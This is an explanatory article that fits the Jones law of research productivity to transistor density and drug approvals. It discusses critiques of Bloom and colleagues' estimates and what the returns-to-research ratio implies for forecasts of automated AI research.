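# Measuring whether research gets harder: fitted progress curves for computer chips, new drugs and artificial intelligence

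## Research productivity and the model behind the fitted curves

Research productivity is the amount of technical progress that a given quantity of research yields. Economists became interested in it because many technologies have improved at a steady percentage rate for decades while the amount of research behind them multiplied. Computer chips are the best-known case. Transistor density doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start of that period. They also found declines in research productivity for most of the crops, diseases and firms they examined. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have since used the method to ask whether AI systems that do research could advance faster than the remaining problems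 get harder.

The method fits a short equation to two time series, one measuring the state of a technology and the other measuring the research that went into it. The values of the equation's three constants determine whether steady progress needs ever more researchers, and what happens if progress itself supplies the researchers.

### Output, effort and their ratio

The output level, A, is the measured level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip. Its growth rate is (1/A)(dA/dt), the proportional change in A per unit of time. With continuous compounding, a technology that doubles every two years has a growth rate of about 35% a year. Research effort, I, is the quantity of research under way at a given moment. Research productivity is the growth rate of A divided by I. If 1,000 researchers sustain growth of 10% a year, and later it takes 2,000 researchers to sustain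 the same growth, research productivity has halved.

This definition measures proportional gains, so a step from one thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as a step from one million to two million, although the second adds a thousand times as many transistors. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that this is a convention, and that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In some fields, there is no growing level to measure, only a count of new items. For drugs, research productivity is the number of newly approved drugs per unit of effort.

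For many technologies, the available data on research effort is spending on research and development (R&D). Economists convert this spending into a number of researchers by dividing it by the wage of skilled workers. For example, a laboratory that employs 100 scientists at $50,000 each spends $5 million a year. If the wage doubles, the same 100 scientists cost $10 million, so research effort measured in dollars would double even though the number of scientists had not changed. Correcting for consumer prices would not solve the problem, because wages rise faster than prices in a growing economy.

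There is also a theoretical reason to divide research spending by the wage. Suppose a country always spends 2% of its income on research, its population stays constant, and better technology makes it richer each year. Its research budget then grows in real terms along with A. Dividing the growth rate by that budget would give a falling ratio even if a fixed number of people produced steady growth forever. Wages also rise with technology, so dividing the budget by the wage removes this false trend. The result is an "effective number of researchers", the number the budget could have hired if laboratories had not also spent some of it on equipment and materials.

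Bloom and colleagues deflate research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This makes some allowance for talent. If firms hire the ablest people first and pay later recruits less, each later recruit adds less to measured effort. But more people now go to college, so the average graduate may be less able than before. The wage series would then understate how fast the price of a given level of skill has risen, and overstate the growth of research effort. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used national income per person instead. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) caution in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, that the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one even after the wage adjustment. Doubling deflated spending may therefore still yield less than twice as much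 useful research.

### The hypothesis of constant research productivity

Many models of economic growth from the 1990s onwards assume that research productivity does not change. In symbols,

(1/A)(dA/dt) = αI,

where α is a constant. A fixed number of researchers then produces a fixed percentage of improvement every year, indefinitely. The assumption has a striking consequence for policy: a government that permanently doubled the number of researchers would permanently double the rate of growth.

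In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that this prediction conflicts with the historical record of industrialised countries, and proposed a modified model. Later data for the United States show the conflict clearly. Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity (economic output per unit of combined labour and capital) has not risen and, if anything, has fallen.

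Defenders of the older hypothesis replied that a growing economy makes more kinds of product, so a rising total of researchers may be spread over more products. The number working on each product could then stay the same, and so could research productivity at that level. National totals cannot test this, so Bloom and colleagues turned to single technologies such as chips and maize, where growth and effort can be measured for the same thing. Within these narrow fields, a constant α implies that an 18-fold rise in effort should bring an 18-fold rise in the growth rate, but they found nothing close to that.

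### The Jones law of motion

The equation that replaced the constant-productivity assumption takes its name from Jones. In the form that Erdil and colleagues use, it reads

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ.

The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace. Its value depends on the units of A, effort and time, so it has little meaning by itself.

The difficulty exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further proportional gains become as the technology advances. When A doubles and effort stays the same, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(−β), so it halves if β = 1 and falls to an eighth if β = 3. If β = 0, the growth rate does not change, and if λ is also 1, the law reduces to the older hypothesis. Economists sometimes compare this rising difficulty to fishing out a pond. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from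 training data, a gain that AI developers have already made and cannot repeat.

A positive β means that progress gets harder in percentage terms, but not necessarily in absolute terms. Multiplying both sides of the law by A gives the absolute rate of progress, dA/dt = θA^(1−β)I^λ. If β is between 0 and 1, a given team adds more transistors each year as the technology improves, but the percentage increase shrinks. If β is 1, the team adds the same number each year, and if β is greater than 1, it adds fewer. Many economists write φ for 1 − β, as Jones (2021) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, so a φ of −2 corresponds to a β of 3.

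The effort exponent λ (lambda) describes how the growth rate changes when more people work at the same time. Doubling research effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, so the rate doubles if λ = 1. It rises by only about 41% if λ = 0.5, because some of the additional researchers duplicate work that others are doing. Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes effect" (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

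There is no consensus on the value of λ. Bloom and colleagues set it to 1 in their main calculations, partly because the wage correction already gives less weight to less talented recruits. They add that duplication may be severe when a field doubles its staff within a year but mild when it grows over decades, so λ may differ between the short and long run. Their estimated declines in research productivity were smaller with λ set to 0.75, but nearly all of them remained.

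The choice matters more for interpretation. Dividing the Jones law by I gives an expression for research productivity:

θA^(−β)I^(λ−1).

A fall in research productivity does not by itself show that a field is getting harder. Productivity can fall because A has risen and the work is harder, or because I has risen and researchers are getting in each other's way. In a field with β = 0 and λ = 0.5, for example, difficulty never increases, but quadrupling research effort only doubles growth, so research productivity halves.

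The rate at which research productivity falls depends on both β and the growth rate of A, so it does not measure β directly. When λ = 1, the yearly rate of decline is β times the growth rate of A. A technology that grows by 40% a year with β = 0.2 loses 8% of its research productivity annually. One that grows by 2% a year with β = 2 loses only 4%, even though each 1% increase in A makes research about 2% harder, compared with 0.2% for the first technology.

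### A scale on which equal effort buys equal steps

The law describes growth at an instant, whereas the historical records cover years or decades. To link the two, move everything that involves A to the left-hand side:

A^(β−1)(dA/dt) = θI^λ.

The left-hand side is the rate of change of A^β/β. Adding up both sides from a time t1 to a later time t2, and multiplying by β, gives

A(t2)^β − A(t1)^β = βθ∫I^λ dt,

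where the integral runs from t1 to t2. On the right is the total research effort over the period, with each moment's effort raised to the power λ to allow for duplication. On the left is the change in A^β. A given total of λ-weighted effort always adds the same amount to A^β, whether the technology is primitive or advanced. Tadepalli describes the result in similar terms, as A^β growing with cumulative research net of duplication.

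Progress on the scale A^β is thus adjusted for rising difficulty, and can be called "difficulty-adjusted progress". The equation is standard, but the name is not an established term in economics.

Suppose that β = 0.5, so that the adjusted scale is the square root of A. Moving A from 1 to 4, from 4 to 9, or from 9 to 16 raises the square root by 1 each time. These steps all take the same λ-weighted effort, even though the first quadruples A and the last does not quite double it. Each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much λ-weighted effort as the one before, which is about 1.4 times as much when β = 0.5 and 4 times as much when β = 2.

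If research effort stays constant, A^β rises in a straight line over time. The technology keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero for any β above zero.

At β = 0, the formula gives every level of A the same value, because A^0 always equals 1. Subtracting 1 and dividing by β gives (A^β − 1)/β, which keeps the equal-steps property because it only shifts and stretches the scale. For small β, A^β = e^(β ln A) is close to 1 + β ln A, so (A^β − 1)/β is close to the natural logarithm, ln A, and equals it in the limit as β approaches 0. For A = 8, the expression equals 2.31 when β = 0.1 and 2.10 when β = 0.01, while ln 8 is 2.08. Equal steps in the logarithm are equal percentage gains, so β = 0 represents constant difficulty, where a fixed team produces exponential growth. A graph of transistor counts on a logarithmic axis therefore measures difficulty-adjusted progress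 only if β is zero.

### Returns to research in steady growth

Separate values for β and λ are hard to obtain, but their ratio is often enough. The returns to research are r = λ/β. To see what the ratio means, take logarithms of the Jones law and differentiate with respect to time. Writing g_A for the growth rate of A and g_I for the growth rate of research effort, the result is

proportional rate of change of g_A = λg_I − βg_A.

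More researchers push growth up through the term λg_I, while rising difficulty pushes it down through βg_A. In balanced growth, where output and effort both grow at constant exponential rates, g_A does not change. The two terms must then cancel, so λg_I = βg_A, and

r = λ/β = g_A/g_I.

If research effort (I) grows by 5% a year and the technology (A) by 10%, then r = 2. Along a balanced path, A is proportional to I^r, so each doubling of effort accompanies r doublings of A. The formula is popular with researchers who have little data because it needs only two growth rates, but its estimates can be badly wrong when growth is not balanced.

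A field with β above zero tends towards such a path if effort grows steadily. When A grows faster than r times g_I, research gets harder faster than growing effort can offset, and progress slows; when A grows more slowly, progress picks up. This explains how chip density could keep to a straight line on a logarithmic graph while research productivity fell sharply. Steady progress therefore depends on continued growth in research effort. In the economy as a whole, Jones argues that this growth ultimately depends on population growth, because education levels and the share of people in research cannot rise for ever.

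### When progress supplies the researchers

So far the growth of research effort has come from outside the technology, since a better transistor does not by itself increase the number of engineers. AI could be different, because AI systems can do research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider the case in which AI does all the research that improves AI, on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the efficiency of the software, A, lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, so research effort is proportional to A. They extend the argument to improvements that make each system more capable rather than more efficient, but only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to such gains, which they call potentially questionable.

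Write I = kA, where k is a constant, and substitute it into the Jones law:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θk^λA^(λ−β).

Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes the work harder, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, r exceeds 1 and every advance speeds up the next. If r equals 1, growth continues at a constant percentage rate. If r is below 1, growth slows because each advance adds less research capacity than the next one requires. Forecasters of AI care about r because it indicates whether fully automated research would accelerate or slow down if computing power and human staff stopped growing.

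Ord derives the same equation but uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the expression for dA/dt. This exponent and the ratio λ/β both have a threshold at 1, but their values can differ. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

An invented example shows how much β can change the outcome. Two fields each start with A = 1, 100 automated researchers and growth of 10% a year. In both, λ = 1 and the workforce grows in proportion to A. The first field has β = 0.5, so r = 2, and the second has β = 2, so r = 0.5. The table gives the year in which each field reaches a given level of A, with its growth rate and research productivity (relative to the start) at that point.

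| Level of A | Researchers | r = 2: year | Growth rate | Research productivity | r = 0.5: year | Growth rate | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10% | 1 | 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 20% | 1/2 | 30 | 2.5% | 1/16 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 15 | 40% | 1/4 | 150 | 0.6% | 1/256 |
| 64 | 6,400 | 17.5 | 80% | 1/8 | 630 | 0.16% | 1/4,096 |

Research productivity falls in both fields. In the field with r = 2, growth still doubles with each fourfold gain in A, because the workforce quadruples while the yield per researcher only halves. Progress can therefore accelerate even when research productivity is falling and β is above zero. These conditions mean that a fixed team would slow down, but they don't determine whether a team that grows with its own results would.

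The difficulty-adjusted scale shows how research can get harder while progress speeds up. In the field with r = 2, the first fourfold gain takes 2,000 researcher-years and the second takes twice as many, 4,000. A team that stayed at 100 people would need 20 years for the first gain and another 40 for the second. The growing workforce completes the first in 10 years and the second in 5.

If the example continues, the field with r = 2 reaches an infinite level of technology in year 20. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for that date as 1/(εcA₀^ε), where A₀ is the starting level, c is θk^λ and ε is λ − β. With A₀ = 1, c = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the result is 20. Technology would not reach an infinite level in reality. Ord treats the infinite value as a sign that some effect missing from the model must take over before that date, and Chan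 and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits. An r above 1 today implies acceleration for as long as r stays above 1, but does not show how long that would be.

The threshold of 1 also depends on research effort being proportional to A and nothing else limiting the work. Erdil and colleagues give an example from growth theory in which a richer economy also accumulates capital, which feeds into research. Growth then accelerates once r exceeds 1 − α, where α now stands for the weight of capital in production, so a lower r is enough. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that a shortage of computing power for experiments can instead make acceleration harder to reach.

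## Transistor density and the growing research effort behind it

Computer chips suit the growth-ratio method better than most technologies because transistors, the tiny switches that carry out a chip's calculations, can be counted, and a few dozen large companies account for the main research spending. The industry also worked to a schedule. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that transistor density would double every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the interval to two years. According to *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022), the industry used this forecast as a guide, and the forecast became self-fulfilling. If companies hired as many engineers as they needed to keep to a fixed timetable, the growth in their research effort fairly directly measures how much harder the timetable became to meet.

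### The record from 1971 to 2014

Bloom and colleagues measure output by the number of transistors on a microprocessor. The counts since 1971 lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic graph, so the economists treat growth as constant at 35% a year, equivalent to a doubling every two years, rather than estimating it separately for each period.

To measure research effort, the economists collected the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers worldwide. They used patents to estimate the share that went to chip research, since many of these companies also do unrelated research. They then divided the total chip-related spending by the wage of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers.

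Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. With output growth assumed constant, research productivity fell by the same factor, an average of 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020.

With growth fixed at 35%, research productivity falls by the same factor that research effort rises. The result therefore depends entirely on which R&D counts as research on denser chips, and Bloom and colleagues tried several measures. Their "narrow" measure multiplies each firm's R&D by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. For Intel, this share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% by 2010, so the narrow measure leaves out most of Intel's later research. The "broad" measure includes all R&D spending by specialist chip firms and applies the patent shares only to conglomerates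 such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung. Some versions also halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that make memory chips or chips for cars and televisions.

The first three columns of the table give their results. The last three show what the growth-ratio method gives for each result, assuming 21.5 doublings of the transistor count over the 43 years and an effort exponent (λ) of 1.

| R&D included | Rise in effort | Yearly fall in research productivity | Doublings of effort | r | β |
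|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 4.2 | 5.2 | 0.19 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 3.0 | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Narrow, conglomerates and newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 3.5 | 6.2 | 0.16 |
| Broad, conglomerates and newer firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| Intel only (narrow) | 347-fold | 13.6% | 8.4 | 2.5 | 0.39 |
| Intel and AMD (narrow) | 352-fold | 13.6% | 8.5 | 2.5 | 0.39 |

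The broad measure rises faster than the narrow one mainly because it counts all the new activities that chip firms took up as they grew. Counting conglomerates and newer firms at half weight raises the narrow figure from 8 to 11, which implies that these companies did a larger share of the research in 1971 than in 2014.

Intel's 347-fold growth mostly reflects its rise from a start-up, with 0.4% of the industry's R&D in 1971, to an industry leader. Its chips also relied on research by equipment makers and competitors, so the Intel row compares the progress of an entire industry with the budget of one firm. It would therefore be a mistake to infer an r of 2.5 from that row.

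### Fitting the curve by hand

A transistor count that doubles every two years for 43 years doubles 21.5 times. An 18-fold rise in research effort is about 4.17 doublings, since 2^4.17 ≈ 18. Dividing 21.5 by 4.17 gives the baseline estimate of r ≈ 5.2, meaning each doubling of research effort accompanied about five doublings of the transistor count.

If λ is 1, the difficulty exponent β is 1/5.2, or about 0.19. Bloom and colleagues get 0.2 from rounded figures, dividing a 7% yearly fall in research productivity by 35% yearly growth in transistor density. If λ were 0.75, β would be about 0.15, but r would still be 5.2, because it is calculated from the two growth rates alone. Two smooth exponential trends are not enough to separate λ from β or to rule out a third trend driving both.

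A β of 0.19 means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before, since 2^0.19 is about 1.14. This increase compounds, so after 21.5 doublings, effort has to be 18 times as high.

Research productivity fell faster in semiconductors, at 6.8% a year, than in the American economy as a whole, at 5.3%. Yet Bloom and colleagues estimate β at only 0.2 for chips, the lowest of the declining cases for which they calculate it, and at 3.4 for the economy. The same arithmetic explains this pattern, which they call a puzzle. The yearly fall is β multiplied by the technology's growth rate, and chips improved more than twenty times as fast as total factor productivity, which grew by about 1.5% a year.

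Research productivity fell faster per year for chips than for total factor productivity, but it fell less per doubling of output. Chip density doubled in two years, during which research productivity fell by about 13%. Total factor productivity growing at 1.5% a year takes 46 years to double, and research productivity would fall by more than 90% over that time. The yearly decline was faster for chips because chip density grew so quickly.

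Bloom and colleagues suggest that chips improved so much because computing is useful almost everywhere. Demand for better chips grew so fast that companies kept paying for more research, even as each unit of research effort produced less improvement. On this account, the steep decline in research productivity is partly a consequence of high returns. A field with a β of 3 and the same growth in research effort would have improved by only about 2% a year, and its research productivity would have fallen just as fast.

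### Which researchers made chips denser

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed criticism of the input data in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They show that the 18-fold rise in effort becomes a fall under four assumptions.

They begin with the narrow measure, which reduces the rise to 8-fold. Next, they suppose that uses for semiconductors have doubled since the 1970s, as products such as solar cells and sensors have grown, so only half of the remaining research concerns denser chips and the rise is 4-fold. They then suppose that the ablest engineers have moved into software. If the typical chip researcher has fallen from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability, they estimate that each one produces a quarter as many ideas, which cancels the rest of the increase. Finally, they suppose that ageing, bureaucratic companies make their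 researchers half as effective, so useful effort has halved since 1971.

Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical exercise and consider it extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. The four steps also differ in quality. The first uses Bloom and colleagues' own measurement. The last does not correct the count of researchers. If bureaucracy has made engineers less effective, research productivity has fallen, but for a reason other than rising technical difficulty.

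Good evidence supports the second step, although the factor of two is a guess. In 2014 the dataset credited Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia with a combined 102,000 effective researchers. All three are "fabless" companies, which design chips but pay others to make them, so they do little research on manufacturing. Guzey and colleagues also print a letter from an employee of two of the firms in the dataset, who writes that most of the firms counted have nothing to do with Moore's law. Image sensors, power supplies and radio chips have their own production processes, many of which have low transistor density.

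The blog Nintil tested this objection by counting only the R&D of companies that make transistors smaller, namely equipment makers and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms. Their combined spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or 8-fold when divided by the wage of skilled workers. Nintil observes that this matches the narrow estimate and concludes that the original result stands.

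The recount implies a faster rise in difficulty than the narrow estimate does, because the 8-fold increase in effort took only 20 years instead of 43. Density doubled ten times while effort doubled three times, which gives an r of about 3.3 and a β of about 0.3. The 8-fold figure probably overstates the growth of effort, for the same reason that the Intel figure does. TSMC gained business from companies that had once made their own chips, including AMD, so some of the increase may be work that moved from one employer to another. Effort still rises when the fabless firms are removed.

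The argument about talent is harder to settle. Dividing R&D spending by the wage allows for differences in ability only if pay reflects them, and Guzey and colleagues give examples where it did not. Steve Wozniak, who went on to design Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, about 1.2 times the average for male graduates. In 1956, the best-paid researcher at the laboratory of William Shockley, who co-invented the transistor, earned five times as much as the worst-paid. If a few exceptional people produce most of the ideas for modest salaries, replacing them with many ordinary engineers would raise measured effort without adding useful research.

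These examples show that pay understates exceptional talent, but they do not show whether, or by how much, the talent of chip researchers declined after 1971. Guzey and colleagues acknowledge that they have no solid data on the change. They point to starting salaries, which were about $187,000 for software engineers at Google when they wrote, compared with $114,000 for hardware engineers at Intel. In a reply that the essay reprints, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone believes that the number of researchers working on Moore's law, adjusted for quality, was the same in 1975 as in 2005.

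All corrections of this type raise r. If useful effort rose only 4-fold, r would be about 11, and if it doubled, r would be 21.5. If it did not rise, β would be zero. The critics' argument therefore implies that chip research was even more rewarding than the baseline suggests.

### Help from outside and missing early research

Two other problems with the input data are easier to bound. Bloom and colleagues raise both themselves.

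Chipmakers may have benefited from advances in other fields, such as materials science, that do not appear in their budgets. Bloom and colleagues argue that such outside help would raise measured research productivity, so it cannot explain a fall. But it does affect r. If outside help grew faster than the industry's own research, total effort rose more than 18-fold, and the true r is below 5.2. Better computers also helped, since, as Guzey and colleagues point out, a modern chip factory could not exist without them. Some of the industry's progress may therefore have come from its own earlier output, but the simple calculation attributes all of it to researchers.

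The data may also miss research from the early years, because companies that disappeared decades ago are easy to overlook. Omitting them would exaggerate the growth of research effort. Bloom and colleagues tried to prevent this by including firms that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. If they still missed half of all research in 1971 and none in 2014, the true rise would be 9-fold and r would be 6.8. They would have to have missed about 94% of the research done in 1971 for there to have been no increase at all.

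### Density as a measure of progress

Guzey and colleagues also question whether percentage growth is the right way to count ideas, since an idea might instead add a fixed number of transistors to a chip. They calculate that the number of transistors per chip was growing about 1.2 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. On that definition, research productivity increased about 64,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the paper, similarly argues that because chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, it is not obvious that the next doubling should take only as much effort as the first.

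Bloom and colleagues reply that they chose exponential growth because the long rise in living standards has been exponential. Whether "ideas are getting harder to find" is a fair description depends on the unit used to measure progress. With β at 0.19, the same fitted curve shows research getting harder in percentage terms and easier in absolute terms.

The estimate depends on how chip technology is measured. Bloom and colleagues use the number of transistors on a chip, which can rise because the transistors shrink or because the chip gets bigger. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* argues that transistors per unit of area are a more meaningful measure. If chips grew larger over the period, density doubled fewer than 21.5 times, so its r is lower.

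Increasing density is also only one way to improve a computer. Clancy's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find? A Short Review of the Evidence*, written for an OECD volume, reports an objection by Kressel, another contributor to the volume. Kressel agrees that doubling the transistor count has become harder, but points out that much research now aims at other goals, such as energy efficiency, on which progress remains strong. If so, the R&D data include work whose results the transistor count leaves out, and r underestimates the returns to chip research in general.

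The value of r depends heavily on whether progress is measured by speed or price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites estimates that the performance of Intel's processors improved by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, while their prices fell by 42% a year. If research effort grew at its long-run average of 6.7% a year over that decade, performance gives an r of about 3.8, and price alone gives about 8. The same paper reports that computing performance per dollar doubled about every two years for the graphics processors (GPUs) used in machine learning. That matches the historical pace of Moore's law and would again give an r of about 5.

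These last figures are rough because the relevant research effort depends on which output is being measured. Nvidia's designers contribute little to transistor density but a lot to what a GPU can do with its transistors. Specialised features such as arithmetic with fewer digits have increased performance per dollar up to tenfold. An estimate for computing per dollar should therefore include fabless firms such as Nvidia, while an estimate for density should leave them out.

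### The slowdown in density

The remaining assumption is that output grew by 35% every year. Early growth was, if anything, faster. Guzey and colleagues cite an increase from 3,500 transistors per chip in 1973 to 134,000 in 1982, which is about 40% a year. In response to claims that Moore's law was slowing, Bloom and colleagues argued that a slowdown would only strengthen their finding. They are right about research productivity, which falls further if growth declines while effort rises, but a slowdown would also make the baseline r too high for the later years.

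More recent evidence points to a marked slowdown. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* reports that by 2022 density was taking more than three years to double, or growing by at most 23% a year. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) compares Nvidia's A100 AI chip with its successor, the H100. Density rose by only 50% in what the paper counts as about three years, and at that rate it would take about five years to double. But Nvidia announced the chips only 22 months apart, in May 2020 and March 2022, which would put the doubling time at a little more than three years, in line with the other estimate.

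The same paper dates the slowdown in the decline of cost per transistor to the 28-nanometre generation of manufacturing technology, and the slowdown in density growth to the later 14-nanometre generation. The price per transistor rose between the A100 and the H100, so if output were measured in transistors per dollar, r for that step would be negative regardless of research effort. GPU performance per dollar could keep improving only because designers got more computation out of each transistor.

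How slower density growth affects r depends on how research effort changed over the same period. The table applies the growth-ratio method to three doubling times and three possible growth rates of effort. The middle column uses the average growth rate of effort for 1971–2014.

| Density doubles every | r if effort grows 3% a year | r if effort grows 6.7% a year | r if effort grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
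| 2 years | 11.6 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 3 years | 7.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 years | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Density growth can slow even if returns to research have not fallen. If companies had cut the growth of their research from 6.7% to 3% a year, density growth would eventually have settled at a lower rate with r unchanged.

But under the Jones law, that adjustment would be slow. If β had stayed at 0.19 and research effort had stopped growing in 2014, density growth would have fallen from 35% to about 23% a year by 2022, a doubling time of just over three years. The reported slowdown is at least that large. If effort in fact kept growing, the old curve no longer fits, and difficulty has risen faster than a constant β of 0.19 allows. A doubling time of five years would fit the curve even less well, because growth would take 22 years to slow that much even with frozen effort.

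The growth-ratio method also understates the change because it assumes steady growth. With effort still rising by 6.7% a year, it gives an r of 3.4 for a doubling time of three years. Fitting the Jones law to the decline in growth from 35% in 2014 to 23% in 2022 gives a β of about 0.43 and an r of about 2.3.

This would barely change a fit to the full record. Under the same assumptions about density and effort after 2014, extending the period to 2022 adds about 3.2 doublings of density to the first 21.5 and lowers the long-run r only from 5.2 to 5.0. An r of 5 is therefore a reasonable summary of the four decades in which Moore's law held, but a poor guide to the next few doublings. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* quotes a semiconductor executive who estimates the current pace at one doubling every five years and thinks the industry is close to its physical limit.

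## New drugs and years of life gained per unit of research

For chips, the transistor count measures the level of the technology, A, in any year. Drug research has no comparable measure of its level. Its longest record is the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each year, divided by what companies spend on research. That ratio fell for 60 years, even though laboratory tools such as DNA sequencing became thousands of times cheaper.

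### Eroom's law

In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell, a former drug-industry analyst, and three colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of R&D, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of roughly 80-fold. They named the trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell's later chapter for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, puts the fall between 1950 and 2010 at roughly a hundredfold. The two figures differ only because of rounding, since halving every 9 years for 60 years gives a 102-fold fall and halving every 9.5 years gives 80-fold.

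The count covers new molecular entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient the FDA has not approved before, and new biological drugs such as antibodies. Approvals fluctuated between about 20 and 30 a year until around 2010 and did not decline, so nearly all of the fall in the ratio of approvals to spending comes from growth in spending. With flat approvals, an 80-fold fall over 60 years means real spending grew by about 7.3% a year.

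A drug approved this year results from research that began long ago, so dividing this year's approvals by this year's spending mismatches the two. Scannell and his co-authors repeated the calculation with spending from five years earlier, and the trend hardly changed. This is because if spending grows by 7.3% a year, spending five years earlier is always about 30% lower, so the lag raises every point on the graph by the same proportion and doesn't change the slope. A lag matters only when the growth rate of spending changes, or over periods so short that a few good years of approvals can determine the trend.

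The spending figures come from a trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), and cover only its members, while the approvals include drugs from every company. If companies outside the association did little research in 1950 and a growing share later, the figures leave out more and more of the true spending, and the real decline was steeper. For example, if outsiders' spending rose from nothing to a third of the members' total, the decline would be 107-fold instead of 80-fold.

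Scannell acknowledges the weaknesses of such series, comparing them to a Frankenstein's monster stitched together from datasets that changed over time. The count treats all approvals as equal, although an approval in the 1960s did not require the evidence that one requires today. New drugs also differ greatly in value, since most bring small clinical gains and little revenue while a few change how a disease is treated.

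### The same record measured in researchers

Bloom and colleagues rebuilt the series from 1970 using the same trade association's annual surveys, but divided spending by the wage of college graduates, as they did for chips. In their working paper, research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity, here approvals per effective researcher, fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, and by 2014 was down fivefold overall. The appendix to the published article, *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), repeats these figures.

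One of them looks wrong. Both versions also give 6.0% a year as the growth in effort over the whole period, which would be a 14-fold rise over 44 years, while a ninefold rise would be only 5.0% a year. The numbers are consistent if the ninefold rise covers 1970–2007, when it would equal 5.9% a year. In that case, approvals were slightly lower in 2007 than in 1970, and nearly three times as high in 2014 as in 1970.

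According to Bloom and colleagues, research productivity fell by 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015, halving every 20 years. Eroom's law has a halving time of nine years, but most of the difference comes from the end date. Between 1970 and 2007, productivity fell 11-fold, which is 6.5% a year, or a halving every 11 years.

The choice of deflator explains some of the rest. If the deflator grows one percentage point faster each year, measured research effort grows one point more slowly, so research productivity falls one point more slowly. Bloom and colleagues show this by adding a point to the annual growth of the graduate wage, in case the average graduate has become less able. The decline in research productivity then slows from 3.5% to 2.5% a year, and the halving time lengthens from 20 to 27 years. Using national income per person as the deflator instead gives a decline of 2.4% a year and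 a halving time of 29 years.

Adjusting research spending with a price index overstates the fall in new drugs per researcher, since wages usually outpace prices. If skilled wages rose one point faster than prices each year from 1950 to 2010, the 80-fold fall per constant dollar would be a 44-fold fall per researcher. The price-deflated series is right for measuring how many drugs society gets for a given sacrifice of other goods, but the wage-deflated series is better for the Jones law.

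In all these versions, each approval took several times as much research by 2010 as it had in 1970. The next step for chips was to obtain r from the two growth rates, but that doesn't work for drugs.

### Why a count of drugs cannot fix r

Calculating r requires the growth rate of A, which cannot be worked out from a count of approvals without also knowing the proportional gain from one drug. A year with 25 new drugs might have improved medicine by 0.1% or by 10%.

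Call this gain c, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same for every drug. If N is the total number of drugs approved so far, the level of drug technology is

A = exp(cN).

If each approved drug raises A by a constant fraction c, then n approvals a year make A grow at a rate of cn. With c = 0.001, for example, 25 approvals a year raise A by 2.5% a year. Research productivity is this growth rate divided by research input, or cn/I. Because c is constant, it cancels out when two dates are compared, so if n/I falls fivefold, research productivity does too. Bloom and colleagues can therefore report how fast research productivity fell without deciding how much each drug adds to A.

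The difficulty exponent β does not have this property. Putting A = exp(cN) into the Jones law and dividing by c gives

n = (θ/c) exp(−βcN) I^λ,

or, in logarithms,

ln n = ln(θ/c) − βcN + λ ln I.

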